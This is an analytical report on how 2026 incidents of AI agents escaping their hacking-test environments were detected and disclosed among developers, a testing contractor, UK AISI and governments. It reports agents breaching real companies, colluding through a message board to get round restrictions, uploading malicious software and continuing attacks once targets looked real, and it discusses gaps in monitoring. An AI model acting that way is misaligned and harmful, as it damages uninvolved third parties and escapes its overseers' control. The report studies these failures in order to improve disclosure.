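| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | 27 July, though one organisation was hard to reach | No public date | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, from the contractor Irregular | Yes, but no public date | Yes, but no public date | 18 September, after press inquiries |
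| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 10 September | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 20 July | No public date | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, one website | No public date | 29 July, from Irregular | Yes, but no public date | No public date | 4 August |
| UK AISI's own tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | UK AISI is itself a government body | By 4 August |
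| Meta, one company | No public date | Late July, by Irregular's account | No public date | No public date | 5 August |

Few warnings to governments are on the public record. ANI reported that Google told federal authorities, but the date isn't public. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. They may not have been required to notify them, because the breaches probably fell below the threshold in California's reporting law, the only such state law then in force.

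The Medicare portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the only case in the table with dates for both the intrusion and the notice to an outside government. The notice came 84 days after the intrusion. It is unclear when the developer discovered the intrusion, so the delay could be due to slow detection, slow reporting or both. During that time, the Australian government had no warning that would have given it reason to search its logs.

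OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service that distributes software packages, in May, but OpenAI revealed this only shortly before Google's confirmation, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Anthropic reported a fourth breach in September, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anyone who counted the year's breaches in early August would have missed at least Anthropic's fourth, Google's three and the Medicare portal. Other breaches may still be undisclosed.

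### The contractor that four developers shared

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking ability before release, ran the tests behind Meta's breach, Google's three and Anthropic's three. In each of Anthropic's cases, Claude reached the internet from Irregular's test environment or while interacting with it. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular's setup had therefore exposed outsiders to agents from four competing developers.

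Nobody warned the other clients after the first breach because nobody had noticed it. Anthropic's earliest case dates to April and Google's to May, but Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's review in late July. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations had gone wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it usually had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours.

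That is only a partial excuse. Irregular wrote that models from several customers had targeted the same real website, because it shared a name with the fictional company in one test. Each developer could at best have noticed only its own model doing this, but Irregular ran the tests for all of them. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that such monitoring was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

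News of the problem spread quickly once Anthropic found it. Anthropic told Irregular on Monday 27 July, and on Wednesday 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the breach by OpenAI's model. According to OpenAI's notice, Irregular also communicated about related cases at other developers. Irregular alerted Google in late July too. An Irregular spokesperson later said that it had notified "all relevant labs" by then, which should include Meta, although neither Irregular nor Meta has given a date. This is the clearest example from 2026 of one developer's discovery leading others to learn of the same fault, and it happened because the developers shared a supplier.

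No published account mentions a direct private warning from Anthropic to OpenAI, Google or Meta. On 30 July Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to review their own tests. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where exchanges are confidential, so Anthropic may also have warned the others privately there. Or it may have left the warning to Irregular, which knew who its other clients were.

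Google knew about its model's breaches for about seven weeks before the public did, and confirmed them on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal asked. It considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. According to ANI, Google compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find their security flaws. But unlike companies that run such programmes, the companies Google's model breached had not agreed to be tested.

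Google's reasoning also does not account for what other testers could learn. They need to know how containment failed, and the failure was the same whether or not the model later stopped. By August, rivals could learn of the fault from Anthropic's report, so Google's silence probably deprived them of little technical knowledge, but it hid how widespread the problem was. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's case that called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties. At that point, the public debate about such duties did not include Google's three breaches.

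Irregular's account, published in mid-August, gave readers no reason to suspect that a fourth developer, Google, was affected. The company wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented. In September, its spokesperson included Google's case when describing which developers it had notified in July. Irregular may have meant "relevant" differently on the two occasions. Before publishing, it had also declined to tell The Record whether there were more incidents than the three developers had announced.

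Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that nothing in Irregular's post "is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular gave no dates or total number of incidents. It also argued that the cases were not materially separate because they had one underlying cause. Woodward rejected this because a shared cause doesn't turn several break-ins into one. The Record's criticism that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties knew seems unfair, because the post states that the company had ensured they were notified, though it doesn't say when.

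A contractor in this position has little freedom to speak, because few developers would hire a tester that publicised their accidents. Irregular delayed its post out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes. Its contracts could have required it to warn every client within a day or so of finding a fault in a shared test, without naming the client whose model exposed it. Irregular has since called for clearer ways to share information across organisations, and wants rules for sharing model transcripts to be agreed in advance.

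Information about the models' internet access did not get through even between Irregular and its own clients. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they had no internet access, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations. A written checklist of who would disconnect the network and who would confirm it might have prevented the breaches without anyone sharing secrets.

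### Warning signs inside OpenAI

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. They also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed an agent doing both in late May, weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day a security team found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. The team took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its importance at the time. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were running commands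 on Hugging Face's systems.

The best-documented case of warnings not being passed on in 2026 happened within one company, OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs before the breach. OpenAI accepted that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. A company can't warn its competitors about a problem if the staff who would send the warning don't know about it.

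OpenAI staff promptly sent one warning outside the company, telling JFrog on 6 July about a flaw in Artifactory that the agents had exploited. Security teams customarily tell a software maker privately about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix. No published account mentions a similar warning to other developers that the agents had organised themselves to get round their restrictions. Those developers were training comparable agents and would have had reason to look for the same behaviour.

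Hugging Face might also have benefited from an earlier warning. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face account credentials that were already exposed online on 13 May and again on 26 May, when they also created repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for telling Hugging Face. A warning in late May would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks to search for exposed credentials, which the agents used again in July.

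### How Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their evidence

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but apparently neither company recognised the connection at that point.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate its agents again. The staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. These facts showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

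The server name could have identified OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI's report doesn't indicate when Hugging Face found it or whether Hugging Face had asked OpenAI about it. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped both companies make the connection, although OpenAI would have had reason to call once it found the credentials. The useful information they exchanged was indicators like those companies already share about human attackers. Once the two companies' staff compared them, they made the connection in less than a day.

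### Two responses to OpenAI's announcement

Anthropic and UK AISI could both read OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and they reacted very differently.

OpenAI's public notice prompted Anthropic to begin searching its past hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day and eventually reviewed 141,006 runs. By 24 July, within three days of the notice, it had identified three breaches in six of those runs. Anthropic credited OpenAI for publishing, and its account is the strongest evidence from 2026 that public disclosure works.

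UK AISI began a hacking test on Saturday 25 July with open internet access and with the developers' filters for hacking requests switched off. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Over the next three days, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, some against real people. The institute wrote that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

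UK AISI may also have lacked a warning that Anthropic could have sent. By 24 July Anthropic knew that its Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems during a test, mistaking them for simulated ones. UK AISI began testing Mythos 5 and other models on 25 July, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Neither Anthropic's report nor UK AISI's account mentions a warning between the two at that time.

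There are fair explanations for this. Anthropic found the breaches on a Friday, needed to confirm them and told the victims on Monday. Irregular's test had an open connection by mistake, while UK AISI had chosen to allow one, so Anthropic's staff may not have seen that the breaches were relevant to UK AISI. A warning could also have gone unrecorded. Still, UK AISI had Mythos 5 under an arrangement with Anthropic, so it was an obvious organisation to call. Access agreements should oblige the developer to tell every outside tester immediately when a model misbehaves in this way elsewhere.

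UK AISI took longer to tell the developers about its own incident than Irregular did. It detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had been responsible for two of the actions. It has not published the date it told Anthropic. UK AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, so the delay probably didn't prolong the incident. But OpenAI could have used those six days to check whether the model was behaving similarly in other tests.

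### What the reports of 26 August added

OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face, in July, contained little that another tester could use. It didn't mention that the agents had cooperated through a message board. OpenAI first described this at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then UK AISI had seen something similar in its own tests, where one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

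On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, and that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

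The independent review covered how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI's staff handled the warning signs. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt also gives these dates, while the version on Redwood's website gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the signs that a team saw in late May and the week OpenAI took to recognise its own agents' attack. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for who knew what inside the company.

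The two OpenAI publications are specific enough for rivals to act on. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in, so a rival can reduce the risk by removing tasks with no known solution. OpenAI also found that its existing system for monitoring what models write as they reason would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on those tests. A competitor can easily check whether its own monitoring has the same gap.

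UK AISI had drawn a related lesson from its own incident about three weeks earlier. Mistakes in its instructions had sometimes led agents to treat a task as impossible within its limits, so the institute began checking that agents could solve each task as intended. OpenAI's figures later gave other testers better evidence for the same precaution.

No rival appears to have publicly attributed a particular change to the August reports. The changes rivals announced mostly followed the July notice or their own breaches. Anthropic promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. UK AISI promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. These promises are similar to the remedies OpenAI described on 26 August, but they came before its report, so they can't be evidence that it worked.

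The practice of inviting outside reviewers spread. OpenAI announced METR's involvement on 29 July, Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR by 30 July, and UK AISI then said it would seek one. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September by promising to embed evaluators, but they were also responding to wider concern about the pace of AI development, so the Hugging Face reports were probably only part of the reason.

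### Coverage

If Irregular's account is right, all four developers that used its faulty test had learned of the fault by the end of July. Other developers and testing firms, including companies outside the FMF such as xAI, had to rely on public notices, which reached them only after a developer had decided to publish.

Warnings reached the people whose systems the agents entered less reliably. Two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic told them, and the company initially struggled to reach the third. In one case, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Claude had uploaded to a public registry. Anthropic notified the registry and a security company that owned one of those systems, but its report doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14. Some of those 14 systems may have been automatic scanners at little risk, but their owners would still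 want to know.

Governments heard the least about these cases. Apart from Google's undated notice and the Medicare case, the published accounts contain almost no mention of anyone telling the authorities. In four of the cases, an official would have learned more from the developers' websites than from any official report that is now public.

### Delay

Detection caused most of the delay in Anthropic's case. Its earliest breach, in April, went undiscovered for at least 85 days. Anthropic then took three days to notify the victims and six to tell the public. OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first internal sighting in late May to connect its agents with an outside victim. It told Hugging Face the day it made that connection and the public the next day.

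Google is the main exception. Its breaches went unnoticed for about two months, and it then kept them from the public for almost as long. The 84 days in the Medicare case might count as either time before detection or time before disclosure. These figures suggest that spending more on reading test logs would have led to earlier warnings than faster exchange between companies.

### Detail

The accounts differ greatly in how much other organisations can learn from them.

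| Account | Scale | Models | Dates of the intrusions | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | Full sequence of events | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal model | Given to the minute | METR and Redwood, for part of the period |
| Anthropic | Three breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Only the month of the earliest | METR |
| UK AISI | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | METR, planned |
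| Google | Three companies | Not the latest Gemini; version withheld | Month only | None reported |
| Meta | One company | Not in its reported statement | None | None reported |
| Irregular | No total | None named | None | None reported |

UK AISI's and Anthropic's figures are particularly useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so other testers can estimate how many transcripts they would have to read to find a similar breach. Anthropic's three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

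Meta shared the least of the four developers. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed the other company's internal systems. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what its model did, although Irregular described the case as similar to Anthropic's. Competitors could learn from Meta's statement that something had gone wrong with the network settings, but not how the model behaved or how anyone caught it.

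### Action by the recipients

Anthropic stopped its tests and searched its records. After Anthropic contacted it, Irregular disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs and warned its other clients. JFrog worked with OpenAI on fixes for its software. In each case, the recipient of the warning had a clear task and could do it alone.

UK AISI's test shows that even an organisation that exists to study these risks can fail to act on a public warning. Readers of an announcement about someone else's accident have to work out whether it applies to them. A message with a specific setting to check, such as whether agents have internet access during hacking tests, would have been harder to ignore.

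Plans for collective action are harder to assess. On 4 August OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers in the following weeks, and Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no date for it. It is unclear whether the meeting happened or what it changed. OpenAI also promised clearer rules for notifying others about incidents during outside tests. These rules would address the problem directly if they specified who must be notified and by when.

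### How strong the case for stovepiping is

The strongest evidence is of failures inside organisations. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the message board and others knew about the damaged server, but the people in charge of the response didn't learn that the two were connected. Nobody at Irregular noticed a pattern in the logs of its tests for several competing clients. The US National Security Agency failed in much the same way before the September 2001 attacks.

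There is also good evidence that information did not reach governments and the public. Google told nobody outside a small group until a newspaper asked, and Irregular's August post left the impression that no other client was involved. The public cases probably understate the problem, since an incident that a company kept secret would not appear in the table.

The evidence that developers kept warnings from one another is much weaker. For most of the time between April and July, the developers had no warning to pass on because they had not noticed their own agents' breaches. After Anthropic discovered its cases, OpenAI learned of its own cases within five days, and Google and Meta probably learned of theirs at about the same time. Anthropic told Irregular quickly, which it would have had no reason to do if it wanted to use the episode against its rivals, although it also needed Irregular's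 help to investigate.

Private exchanges also leave no public record. Outsiders know about Irregular's message of 29 July only because OpenAI mentioned it a week later, and they learned about its message to Google only in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI may have sent each other similar warnings through the FMF exchange in July without anyone else knowing. The lack of public mention is therefore weak evidence that nobody sent such a warning.

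All four developers had a commercial interest in showing that they had acted responsibly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published long lists of the steps they had taken. Neither list mentions the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). If a company had used the FMF's exchange to warn its rivals, it could have said so without revealing the content, and doing so would have improved its reputation. The omission is some evidence that no company did.

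The FMF could easily settle much of this question by stating whether any member used the exchange to warn others about agents leaving their test environments between late May and 5 August, and the date the first warning arrived. This would reveal no technical details, and would show whether the exchange worked when four of its six members needed it at the same time.
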